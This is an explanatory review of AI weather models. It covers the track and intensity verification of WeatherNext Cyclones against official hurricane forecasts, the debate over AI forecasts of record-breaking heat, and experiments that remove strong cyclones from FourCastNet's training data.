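A hurricane mostly drifts with the winds around it, which extend over thousands of kilometres, so a good track forecast depends largely on a good global forecast. The supplement to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that WeatherNext Cyclones had a CRPS 10.8% lower on average than the IFS ensemble on 2023 weather. The team scored both models against the same ECMWF analysis, which GenCast's original comparison didn't do.

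Intensity, which forecasters measure as the highest sustained wind, is harder to predict. The strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye, and a grid with points 28 km apart is too coarse to capture them. Reading the highest wind directly off GenCast's maps therefore makes storms appear much too weak.

WeatherNext Cyclones gets around this with extra output maps. One gives the probability that a storm's centre lies at each location. Others give the properties the storm would have if its centre were there, including maximum wind, central pressure and how far winds of three strengths extend in each of four directions. The developers trained these maps on IBTrACS, an archive of nearly 5,000 storms in which experts have estimated those properties. A separate program then follows the centre from one time step to the next and reads the storm's properties from the maps.

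The network therefore estimates the peak wind from the large-scale weather without simulating the ring of wind around the eye. A referee pointed out that the estimated storm does not affect the weather around it, and that the method is closer to statistical downscaling than to a simulation of the storm's core. That seems right, and although it does not change the measured accuracy, it means that intensity forecasts depend heavily on what past storms did in similar surroundings.

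In the team's own experiments, adding storm records to the training improved track forecasts only marginally, and only five to seven days ahead. Reading intensity from the new maps, instead of deriving it from the ordinary weather maps, consistently reduced intensity errors.

### What the extra day means

According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as two-day forecasts from earlier models. The main test used storms from 2023 and 2024, and for each year the developers retrained the model only on data up to the end of the previous year. Its three-day forecasts had an average error of around 100 km in position and 11 knots (20 km/h) in intensity.

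The team measures a gain in hours by choosing an error size and comparing how far ahead each model can forecast before its average error reaches that size. WeatherNext Cyclones could forecast 27 hours further ahead than the IFS ensemble before its average position error reached 300 km. Its position error was also about 100 km smaller. The IFS ensemble had gained only about 22 hours between 2005–2014 and 2015–2024, and Google bases its comparison with a decade of progress on that gain.

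For an intensity error of 15 knots (28 km/h), the gain was 40 hours over HWRF, a physics-based hurricane model that the US weather agency NOAA has since replaced with newer models. The team chose HWRF because its long record allows a comparison over time, and HWRF had gained about 31 hours in a decade. WeatherNext Cyclones was also more accurate on average than HAFS, one of the newer models, but there were more cases in which HAFS had the smaller intensity error.

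Some choices in the test favour Google's model, and at least one works against it. The team compared the average of its ensemble with single forecasts from HAFS, which gives the average an advantage because random errors partly cancel. The comparison also counts a forecast only if every model predicted that the storm would exist. Another referee noted that this favours a model that misses many storms but does well on the few it predicts, and asked for the hit rates. The team put its own model at a disadvantage by assuming that the IFS ensemble reaches forecasters after six hours, when they usually wait twelve. None of these choices seems to matter enough to account for a gain of 27 hours in track.

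The bigger qualification is that the extra day is a gain over individual models, while people on the coast receive the official forecast. Experts make that forecast by combining many models, and it is usually more accurate than any one of them. How much the public gains depends on how much Google's model improves on the official forecast.

### Two seasons against the official forecast

*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts with the models, using positions and intensities that the Center had reassessed after each storm. In the Atlantic, the mean of Google's ensemble had slightly smaller track errors than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and no other model beat Google's over that range. The official track errors averaged 37 km at 12 hours and 300 km at five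 days, and were smaller than the average of the previous five years at every lead time.

In the eastern Pacific, Google's model did best from two to five days ahead. The official forecasts there also set accuracy records at several lead times. Forecasters had Google's output as guidance, so it may have contributed to those records, which makes the two harder to compare.

Google DeepMind's main example of real-world impact is Hurricane Melissa, one of the season's three Category 5 storms, which hit Jamaica in October 2025. Four days before landfall, the Center predicted a major hurricane over western Jamaica and was 20 km out. In a slide presentation, NOAA describes Google's track forecasts for Melissa as comparable to the official ones or slightly better, and considerably better than those of every other individual model. For Hurricane Erin in August, Google's model was best on both track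 and intensity for the first three days, according to WPLG Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025).

Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science operations officer, says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, however, wrote in WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) that AI had beaten the official forecast at nearly every lead time. The verification report's results for Atlantic tracks in 2025 are closer to Lowry's account. Google's model led at six of the eight lead times, but only slightly, and the comparison leaves out the first two of the season's 13 storms because the model wasn't yet available. Such a small lead over so few storms could be luck, though the results in the Pacific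 and on the storms of 2023 and 2024 make that less likely.

Google's lead was larger in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September, Google's five-day track forecasts for the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific combined were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones. Google's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and both were less accurate than those from HCCA, a program that combines several models and corrects their usual errors.

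CBS News' *Hurricane Isaias makes landfall on Gulf Coast as Category 2 storm* (2026) calls Isaias, which struck in October, the first Atlantic hurricane of the year. Lowry's September figures therefore cover no Atlantic hurricanes, only weaker Atlantic storms and storms in the Pacific, where Google's model did best at long range in 2025. The figures are good evidence about track forecasts, but they don't show how well the model forecasts intensity in the Atlantic. The Center dated its 2025 verification 30 March 2026, so a full account of 2026 will probably appear in spring 2027.

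James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compiled the figures that Lowry uses. Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez are also co-authors of the *Nature* paper, so the people scoring the model have worked with its developers. This is a smaller problem than in most fields, because the storms' positions are public and the errors are easy to recalculate. One of the *Nature* referees had independently tested Google's live forecasts and found them better than existing models on intensity and rapid intensification, the sudden strengthening that forecasters find hardest to predict.

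All these season figures score the ensemble mean. They don't measure whether the forecast probabilities are right, though estimating probabilities is the main reason for generating many members. The evidence on probabilities comes from the tests on past storms, where WeatherNext Cyclones gave more reliable probabilities than the IFS ensemble for a storm's path and for damaging winds. A port manager needs such probabilities to decide whether to close. If closing the port costs $1 million and avoids a loss of $20 million when the storm hits, closing saves money on average whenever the chance of a hit is above 5%. In 2026 Google raised the number of members from 50 to 1,000, which makes estimates of such small chances much steadier.

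### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias made landfall near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, at 8:30 pm local time on 9 October 2026. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Public Advisory Update* (2026) gives maximum sustained winds of 105 mph (165 km/h) and a central pressure of 971 millibars. That wind speed makes Isaias a Category 2 hurricane (96 to 110 mph), but it is a real-time estimate that the Center may revise after the season.

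Conventional models had first forecast that the storm would head towards southeastern Louisiana, some 300 km further west. Google's model pointed to the western Panhandle from the start, Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. According to the Center's director, Michael Brennan, the model predicted intensity less accurately than the Center's blended forecast did. Meszaros gives no error figures for either.

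A 300 km track error changes which towns need to evacuate. It also changes where the surge is highest, which is usually to the right of the storm's path. At Panama City Beach, east of the landfall, a gauge recorded water 5.6 feet (1.7 metres) above the normal high-tide mark. The water there would probably have risen far less if the hurricane had come ashore in Louisiana. An intensity error, by contrast, mostly affects how much protection people need along a coast that is already preparing.

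For Isaias, forecasters would have done best to give Google's model a lot of weight on track and less on intensity. This fits the wider pattern in 2026, which is better evidence than a single storm. Nobody could have known in advance that this particular track forecast would be right.

### Why forecasters blend models and avoid sudden changes

Averaging the most accurate model's track forecast with a less accurate one can improve it, because different models make different errors. Suppose one model has a typical track error of 70 km and another has 100 km. If their errors are unrelated, the simple average of the two forecasts has a typical error of about 61 km, which is better than either. If the errors are strongly related, with a correlation of 0.8, the average has an error of about 81 km, and the forecaster would do better to use the first model alone.

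A weaker model therefore helps only if it fails at different times from the others. Hogsett says that AI and physics-based models are complementary because they make different types of errors. They are not fully independent, though, because Google's model and ECMWF's model both start from ECMWF's analysis. HCCA weights each model by its past performance. A *Nature* referee notes that adding Google's model to the Center's blends greatly improved them, which matters more to the public than whether the model is the best on its own.

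The Center also tries to keep its forecasts steady between the updates it issues every six hours during a hurricane, whereas models can swing back and forth. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the western Hawaiian islands in September 2026, Google's model had much smaller track errors than its competitors, including the official forecast, but Lowry notes that its forecasts jumped around erratically at first. An emergency manager who ordered an evacuation after one run and cancelled it after the next would soon lose people's confidence, even if the average error was small.

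Forecasters therefore move the official track gradually until they can tell a real trend from a temporary jump. Lowry says the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep the track steady. Part of Google's lead may reflect that choice, since nobody penalises the model for changing its track. A larger ensemble can reduce the jumps somewhat, because random sampling alone moves the mean of 50 members by about 14% of the ensemble's spread, but the mean of 1,000 by only about 3%. A larger ensemble can't remove jumps caused by new observations changing the starting state.

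Brennan thinks forecasters also have a job in working out, from a storm's track and wind speed, the hazards people will face, such as surge and flooding. A good track forecast is only one input to a hazard forecast.

### Right without a known reason

Franklin told Michigan Public (2025) that AI models have no understanding of physics, which makes some meteorologists uneasy. "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," Lowry told Meszaros, and the same is true of forecasts they get wrong. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, shares this discomfort. Google DeepMind also calls it an open question how the model can be so accurate on such a coarse grid. A smaller version does well with grid points 111 km apart.

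Part of the answer is that a coarse grid can represent the large-scale winds that steer a storm, and that the intensity estimates draw on thousands of past storms. Researchers have not yet explained how a storm's surroundings can contain so much information about the strongest wind near the eye.

People can have good reason to rely on a forecast they can't explain. If a model has been more accurate than the alternatives over many storms that weren't in its training data, that is strong evidence it will do well on similar storms. Forecasters know the equations in physics-based models, but they already decide how much to trust each one mainly from its past errors, and HCCA calculates its weights directly from those errors. It would be strange to apply a stricter standard only to the model with the smallest track errors.

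But a model's record on one task doesn't justify trusting it on another. ECMWF's AI model was about as good as Google's on tracks in 2025, but it had negative skill on intensity, meaning its errors were larger than those of a simple baseline that uses only past storm behaviour and the storm's recent trend. Anyone who had trusted its intensity forecasts because of its tracks would have badly underestimated the danger. Researchers also dispute how well GenCast and WeatherNext 2 forecast record heat, and success with hurricanes doesn't settle that question.

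Explaining a model's errors can help developers correct them, as the same case shows. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent problem in AI weather models, which make storms too weak. ECMWF's developers knew their model had this problem and added a correction that cut the intensity error to about a third in tests on 2025 storms. So far the correction applies only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble. With an explanation, forecasters can also anticipate trouble with an unusual storm before the model has failed on one, which they can't do from a record of past successes. Hogsett says that researchers are working on ways to show forecasters why an AI model produced a particular result.

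The current version of Google's system also has a live record of less than two seasons, because the company keeps changing it. On 25 September 2025, Google replaced the program that reads storms from the network's maps, which improved forecasts of intensity and, by a larger margin, of how far damaging winds extend. Lowry told Meszaros that AI models can receive updates within months or even weeks, while physics-based models get at most one a year. Fast updates are a large part of why AI models improve so quickly, but each update leaves forecasters with a version that has little live record.

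Developers can make up for much of this by running each new version on past storms that it didn't see in training. Google's team did so for the 2025 season, comparing the old program, the new one and the mixture that forecasters had received. Rerunning physics-based hurricane models over whole seasons takes a lot of time and computing, but Google's model needs only about a minute per member, so Google could test every update this way before forecasters have to depend on it.

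## The dispute over whether AI forecasts miss record heat

AI models learn from past weather, so there is reason to doubt their forecasts of record heat. In April 2026, a study in *Science Advances* seemed to confirm that doubt. Four more studies followed by October, and most of their results favoured the AI models. The researchers used many of the same forecasts, but they differ mainly in how they score a forecast of a rare event and in which reconstruction of the weather they treat as the truth.

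### Physics ahead on record days

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared ECMWF's HRES with three deterministic AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They counted a temperature as a heat record if it exceeded every ERA5 value for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, roughly the models' training period. A mild January day in Siberia can therefore break a heat record. In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. With about 244,000 grid cells and two readings a day, roughly one in 1,100 temperatures was a heat record.

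Across all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models did better on wind. But HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The pattern was the same in 2018. The AI models also forecast too few records, and the further a temperature went beyond the old record, the further their forecasts fell short.

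In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang explains that AI models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling" at the extremes of the past. Physics-based models have no such limit in principle, because their equations apply at any temperature. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concludes that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

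### The forecaster's dilemma

The main comparison scores forecasts only on days when a record was broken. This favors any model that predicts records too often, because its false alarms aren't counted. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose that, given today's weather, there is a 90% chance that tomorrow's high will be 30 °C and a 10% chance that it will be 40 °C, which would be a record. The table gives the mean squared error of four ways of forecasting such days.

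| Forecast | Error on record days | Error on all days |
|---|---|---|
| Always 40 °C | 0 | 90 |
| The average, 31 °C | 81 | 9 |
| The median, 30 °C | 100 | 10 |
| A random draw, which gives 40 °C one time in ten | 90 | 18 |

Suppose the temperature reaches 40 degrees on record days and averages 31 over all days. Always forecasting 40 is perfect on record days but useless otherwise, while always forecasting 31 is best over all days but nine degrees too low on record days. An AI model trained on squared error learns to predict the average, so it will look bad on record days even if it works as its developers intended. Models trained on absolute error, such as Aurora, learn to predict the median and look even worse on those days.

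HRES is a single physical simulation, so it is most like the random draw. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing an average with a single possible outcome is unfair, because averaging mutes the extremes that a simulation preserves.

The example shows that this can't be the whole explanation. On record days the random draw does worse than the average, because it usually misses the record too and adds scatter. Whatever the outcome, the expected squared error of a draw exceeds that of the average by the variance of the distribution. If HRES gave a perfect random draw and an AI model gave the exact average, both based on the same information, HRES would have the larger expected error on record days too. So something else must have helped HRES. It could have better information,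 it could predict records too often, or the data used as the truth could favor it.

One of Wessel and colleagues' own findings also supports this. When heat records were broken in 2022, HRES forecast a higher temperature than the IFS ensemble average in more than 80% of cases. A typical member of a well-calibrated ensemble would do so about half the time. HRES ran on a finer grid than the ensemble in 2022, and the records were taken from HRES's own starting fields, so its forecasts probably shared some local warm spots with the data used to check them.

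The growing shortfall is also weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks. If temperatures at a place follow a bell curve, an ideal forecast that accounts for 90% of their variance will be 1 °C too low on average on days that turn out 10 °C above normal, and 1.5 °C too low on days 15 °C above normal. The shortfall grows in a straight line, much as in the *Science Advances* study, even though this forecast has no ceiling. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this argument more generally in *Beyond the record*. With a hard ceiling, each extra degree of heat above it would add a full degree to the shortfall, so the steepness of the line is a better test than the fact that it slopes.

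Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and added checks that count false alarms. The most convincing one compares precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, with recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. They shifted each model's forecasts up and down to vary the balance between the two, so a model whose only fault was running too cool could match the others. HRES still had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall.

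A forecaster can't pass this test just by predicting records all the time. The test's weakness is that, in the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 but checked HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, which HRES starts from. When they also checked versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather built for operational use against that analysis, HRES again had the smaller errors on records.

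### Misses and false alarms

In October, Zhang joined some of the critics to find out why the studies' results differed. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, using forecasts from 708 start times in 2022. It kept the earlier definition of a record and checked all four models against ECMWF's operational analysis. The models made very different mistakes in forecasting heat records over land, with results pooled over lead times from one to ten days.

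| Model | Share of actual records missed | Share of forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES predicted just over half of the heat records, but only about one in three of its record forecasts were correct. Aurora predicted only about a quarter of the records, but seven in ten of its record forecasts were correct.

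The ranking therefore depends on which errors the score includes. When only record days were scored, HRES ranked first, as in the earlier study. The team then scored all days with a squared error that emphasizes temperatures beyond the record. On that score, HRES was clearly the worst at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally the best.

The second score isn't neutral either, because it penalises a false alarm more than a missed record. If the record is 38 °C, it gives 4 penalty points to a forecast of 36 °C when the day reaches 40 °C, and 12 to a forecast of 40 °C when the day reaches only 36 °C. A hospital that fears an unexpected heatwave more than an unnecessary rota change would want a score that penalises the missed record more.

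The global results support the idea that HRES benefited from forecasting too many heat records. With the oceans and Antarctica included, HRES forecast only 0.36 heat records for each one that occurred, and Aurora had smaller errors than HRES at every lead time, even on record days alone.

For cold and wind over land, though, HRES forecast about the right number of records and still had the smallest errors for record-breaking events, so overforecasting can't explain its advantage. The reference data may have helped HRES, since the analysis comes from the same system, but the AI models may also have been less accurate than the ideal average.

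Biegert and colleagues also measured separately how much information each model's forecasts contain and how well calibrated they are. A forecast of a single temperature is well calibrated if it matches the average of the temperatures observed when that forecast is made. The four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. Most of the difference in scores came from calibration.

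Users can correct much of a calibration error. A city that knows its AI forecast is too low in extreme heat can issue a warning whenever the forecast comes within a degree or two of the record. It will warn of more record highs but also issue more false alarms.

### The information in a single forecast

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) had already tried to measure this information for 2020 in a June study from the same group, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. For a given place and lead time, they replaced each of a model's forecasts with a probability distribution built from the outcomes that followed similar forecasts, requiring only that a higher forecast never lead to a lower distribution. They then calculated the CRPS of these distributions, counting only the part beyond a record.

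They call the result the potential CRPS. If a model forecasts 35 °C whenever the temperature turns out to be 40 °C, and 29 °C whenever it turns out to be 30 °C, its potential score is perfect, even though it has never forecast 40 °C.

By this measure, GraphCast beat HRES on records of temperature, wind, air pressure and rain at every lead time. The main reference was ERA5, which GraphCast was trained on. The October study applied the same measure to 2022, with ECMWF's analysis as the reference. HRES did best at short lead times but no longer consistently beat the AI models at longer ones. Using ERA5 as the reference therefore probably contributed to GraphCast's lead in 2020.

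The word "potential" is also important because the method uses the outcomes of 2020 to build the distributions for 2020. Distributions built from earlier years would contain only temperatures that had already occurred, so the forecast chance of breaking a record would always be zero. The study therefore shows that AI forecasts contain useful information about records, but a forecaster needs another way to turn that information into a probability.

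### Ensembles and the records of 2022

An ensemble gives that probability directly. Wessel and colleagues compared Google DeepMind's GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with the IFS ensemble, using forecasts for land areas in 2022 made 12 hours to five days ahead. They again took the records from ERA5 for 1979 to 2017, but used a separate record for each time of day, so an exceptionally hot night can also break a record. They checked the forecasts mainly against ECMWF's operational analysis.

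Depending on lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble had forecast, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. In those cases, anyone who estimated the probability by counting members would have put the chance of such a temperature at zero.

London on 19 July 2022 was one such case. Four and a half days ahead, all the ensembles gave similar forecasts. At 36 and 12 hours ahead, every IFS member predicted a lower temperature than London reached, while the AI ensembles, especially GenCast, still gave that temperature a substantial probability. For Brussels on the same day, the AI ensembles at first predicted temperatures that were too high.

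The difference in ensemble size explains little of this. The IFS ensemble had 50 members, GenCast had 56 and WeatherNext 2 had 64. In a calibrated ensemble, the outcome is higher than every member about 2.0% of the time with 50 members and 1.5% with 64. The extra members might cut the misses by a quarter, but WeatherNext 2 had fewer than half as many misses as the IFS ensemble.

A count of missed records leaves out false alarms, so Wessel and colleagues also used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record is broken, 0 if it isn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. Since the score includes every day, a model can't improve it by forecasting too many records. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than the IFS ensemble's,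 and GenCast's was 21% better.

They also checked tail calibration, which is whether the forecast probabilities are reliable for extremes. An ensemble can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for extremes, because ordinary days dominate the average.

Tail calibration means that both how often records are broken and by how much match the forecast probabilities. If a model gives a 50% chance that any new record will beat the old one by more than 1 °C, about half of the new records should do so.

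About 97 heat records occurred for every 100 that WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied. The figure was 94 to 96 for GenCast and 148 for the IFS ensemble, whose probabilities were therefore much too low. The margins were also very close to correct for both AI ensembles.

Forecast centres don't usually issue a raw ensemble, however. They correct it first, using its past errors. Wessel and colleagues therefore included a version of the IFS ensemble with a standard correction, which replaces the members with a bell curve at each grid cell and lead time:

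mean = a + b × (ensemble mean) + a seasonal term

variance = c + d × (ensemble variance)

They estimated the coefficients from forecasts for 2018 and 2019. The corrected ensemble missed only 9–16% of the 2022 records, about as few as the AI ensembles. Its Brier score was 14% better than the raw ensemble's, but WeatherNext 2's was still about 12% better than that. Only 72 records occurred for every 100 that the correction implied, probably because a bell curve gives too much weight to extreme heat.

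The raw IFS ensemble thus missed so many records largely because of local biases and too narrow a spread, which two years of past forecasts were enough to correct. A fair comparison for a national weather service is between an AI ensemble and the corrected physics-based one. The AI ensemble still does better in that comparison, but its advantage is about half as large as it is over the raw ensemble.

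### Which data count as the truth

The choice of verification data matters as much as the choice of score. By Wessel and colleagues' definition, ECMWF's analysis contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Many of the others were close together in place and time, but for each one, switching the reference dataset still turned a correct forecast into a false alarm, or the reverse.

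When forecasts were scored against ERA5, the IFS ensemble had a better Brier score for heat records than the AI ensembles three days ahead, but the AI ensembles did better at three and a half days, when most of the land is in daylight. By contrast, an older version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the IFS ensemble against ERA5 in 2020 but was the worst of the models against the analysis.

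The models' training data probably explain this. In mountains, for example, ECMWF's analysis shows temperature contrasts that ERA5's coarser grid smooths out. A model that has learned those contrasts scores well when checked against ECMWF's analysis but poorly against ERA5.

Weather stations provide a more independent check, although both reconstructions also use station readings. Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts at 5,778 stations, defining records from each station's own history. WeatherNext 2's Brier score was better than the IFS ensemble's by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, while GenCast's was better by 7% and 16%. In this test, the AI ensembles missed 50–52% of the records, compared with 62–63% for the raw IFS ensemble.

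Some of these misses are unavoidable, since one thermometer can easily be hotter than the average of a grid cell some 28 km wide. Still, every raw ensemble failed to include about half or more of the local records. People live with the temperature in their own town, so the station results are the best guide to what a user would gain. They support a moderate advantage for the AI ensembles, much smaller than one would infer from the gap between 9–17% and 39–45%.

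The choice of reference also weakens the original case against AI on temperature. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, with two-day forecasts and the same reference for every model. The three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors against ECMWF's analysis. For heat, the ranking still reversed when they kept only cases where both HRES and the AI model had forecast a record. Zhang and colleagues had used a similar selection to avoid the forecaster's dilemma, so their check doesn't settle the dispute either.

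Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested four AI ensembles on 2022, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, and defined records from ERA5 for 1979 to 2021. The longer period matters because WeatherNext 2 trained on data up to 2021, so if the baseline ended in 2017, some of the 2022 "records" might have been no hotter than days in its training data. Under the stricter definition, the four ensembles still beat the IFS ensemble by 18–34% for heat two days ahead, on a version of the CRPS that counts only the part beyond the record.

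For heat that exceeded the old record by twice the typical year-to-year variation in the month's highest temperature, the AI ensembles' advantage grew to 55–62%. This is only weak evidence against the implicit ceiling, because just 28 such cases occurred, each a single grid cell at a single time, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave. The IFS ensemble's probabilities also implied eight times as many of these extremes as ERA5 contained, so the AI ensembles gained mostly by giving less probability to extremes that didn't happen. Even at the ordinary record threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from days without a record.

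Fewer false alarms help a power company that pays for reserve capacity each time it prepares for extreme demand. They are less help to a health service whose main concern is a heatwave that was not forecast. Wessel and colleagues' results are more encouraging for the health service, because their AI ensembles also missed fewer of the records that occurred, including at weather stations.

Engelke's claim that physics-based models remain indispensable is therefore too strong if it means that AI ensembles can't forecast record heat. It is still correct in that both of Google's ensembles rely on physics-based models for their starting state and training data.

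### Wind, rain and other years

The results for wind differ from those for heat. In the October comparison of single forecasts, the three AI models missed 90–96% of the wind records over land, while HRES missed 62%. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records in 2020 whichever reference they used, so the original finding has held up better for wind than for heat.

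Ensembles narrow the gap between AI and physics-based forecasts of records, but some AI ensembles still do worse. Two days ahead, three of the four AI ensembles beat the IFS ensemble on wind records by 16–19%, while the small GenCast was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was slightly worse than the IFS ensemble on winds far beyond the record, and its probabilities implied five times as many such winds as occurred. These tests used grid points 1.5 degrees apart, up to about 170 km, and didn't include gusts, so they provide little evidence about forecasts of the winds that bring down trees.

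There is hardly any evidence for rain. Zhang and colleagues left it out because ERA5's rainfall has large regional biases, and Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature. GraphCast did well on rain records in the June study, but the reference was ERA5. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues point out in *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) that ERA5 doesn't directly use rainfall measurements such as those from radar, and that it often differs greatly from rain gauges. A model could therefore reproduce ERA5's wettest days very well and still be wrong about a flood.

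The ensemble results for heat also rest mainly on a single year, 2022. The hundreds of thousands of records are not independent, because one heatwave over a million square kilometres can produce nearly 20,000 of them in five days, and a model that gets the heatwave right gets most of those records right. Wessel and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the year in five-day blocks. That shows how much the result depends on particular weeks of 2022, but not how it would change in a year with different heatwaves. ECMWF has since moved its ensemble to a finer grid, which could reduce its errors in mountains and along coasts.

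Extreme Weather Bench could help with some of these problems. It collects heatwaves and other dangerous events from 2020 to 2024, checks temperatures against weather stations where enough of them exist, and includes borderline events so that a model can't score well by always forecasting a dangerous event. Its first version scores only single forecasts, so it can't yet test probability forecasts, where the AI ensembles did best.

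These tests all define records locally, so none of them measures how well an AI model forecasts heat that is unprecedented anywhere in the world. London's temperature in July 2022 broke the local record but would have been unremarkable in Seville, and a global model's training data includes many such days. To test a model on heat beyond anything in its training data, researchers have to remove the extremes from that data, as they have done with the strongest tropical storms.

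## Storms removed from the training data

A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but doesn't appear in the record. Researchers can't wait for enough real ones to test a model, but they can make artificial ones by deleting strong storms from the training data and testing the model on storms of that strength.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an early deterministic model from Nvidia. They chose FourCastNet because it takes much less computing to train than GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. Each version still took about a week to train on four graphics processors, and the team trained 25.

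### One model, five training sets

The training data were ERA5 maps from 1979 to 2015. The team measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Cyclones are weaker in ERA5 than in reality, so the team based its thresholds on their pressures in ERA5. There, 988 hectopascals (hPa, the same as millibars) corresponds roughly to a Category 3 cyclone and 970 hPa to a Category 5.

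Each training sample is a map of the whole world, so deleting a cyclone also deletes all the other weather at that moment. The team removed every sample with a strong tropical cyclone, which was a quarter of the data. To separate the effect of missing cyclones from the effect of having less data, they also made a control set by deleting a random quarter of the samples while keeping all the strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each set.

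| Training set | Samples deleted | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | none | fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Control | a random 25%, none with a strong cyclone | about as good as with the full set |
| No strong cyclones | all with tropical pressure below 988 hPa (25%) | pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| None in the western Pacific | those with such a cyclone there | many western Pacific storms well below 970 hPa |
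| None in the North Atlantic | those with such a cyclone there | clearly better in the Atlantic than with no strong cyclones anywhere |

The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 strength in the ERA5 reanalysis. One of them never happened and was created by mistake by ECMWF's physics-based model when it produced the reanalysis, according to the study's *Supporting Information* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). For each storm, the team ran each network from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 255 forecasts per training set.

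Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in one day in September 2023, shows the difference most clearly. With the full and control training sets, almost all forecasts had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, about a day late. Without strong cyclones in the training data, every forecast had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, and none had its pressure falling below 980 hPa in five days.

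The other storms followed the same pattern. If a forecast started while the cyclone was still weak, the model trained without strong cyclones predicted its strengthening reasonably well for about a day, until the cyclone approached the 988 hPa limit. If the cyclone was already stronger at the start than any in the training data, the model weakened it towards the range in that data. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because they had become unstable and were about to break down.

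This is much better evidence of a ceiling than the shortfall on record heat, which even an ideal forecast of the average outcome would show. The control used the same loss function, the same amount of data and the same starting states, and its forecasts reached Category 5. The starting states must therefore have contained enough information to predict the intensification, and the version trained with storms removed lacked only examples of what happens next.

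A forecaster could not have spotted the problem from the usual scores, because all versions did about equally well on global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of the Category 5 storms. The ensemble would not have helped either, since all 255 forecasts for Lee predicted a storm that was far too weak. Someone who used such a model to simulate the worst possible hurricane would probably get one about as strong as those in its training data, however many times they ran it.

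### What carries over from another ocean

The version trained without strong tropical cyclones still had many storms with pressures below 988 hPa in its training data, because winter storms outside the tropics often get that deep. Those storms didn't help it forecast strong tropical cyclones. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. Winter storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and their winds are arranged differently. In the tropics, wind speeds rise steadily as the pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, while outside the tropics very low pressure often comes with light winds.

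Cyclones from another ocean did help. The versions trained without strong cyclones from one ocean still forecast strengthening for every storm they were tested on there. In the western Pacific, the version trained without that ocean's strong cyclones did as well as the version trained on everything for 3 of 13 storms. It did less well on the other ten, possibly because about half of all the deleted cyclones came from that ocean, which left far fewer strong ones to learn from. The Atlantic result is based on only four storms.

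Sun and colleagues call this "translocation," meaning that the model applies what it learned in one region to a similar event in another. Extrapolation means forecasting an event stronger than any similar one in the training data, anywhere in the world. To forecast a Category 5 storm in the Atlantic, a model that has seen such storms only in the Pacific must translocate, while a model that has seen nothing above Category 2 must extrapolate. FourCastNet translocated fairly well but failed to extrapolate.

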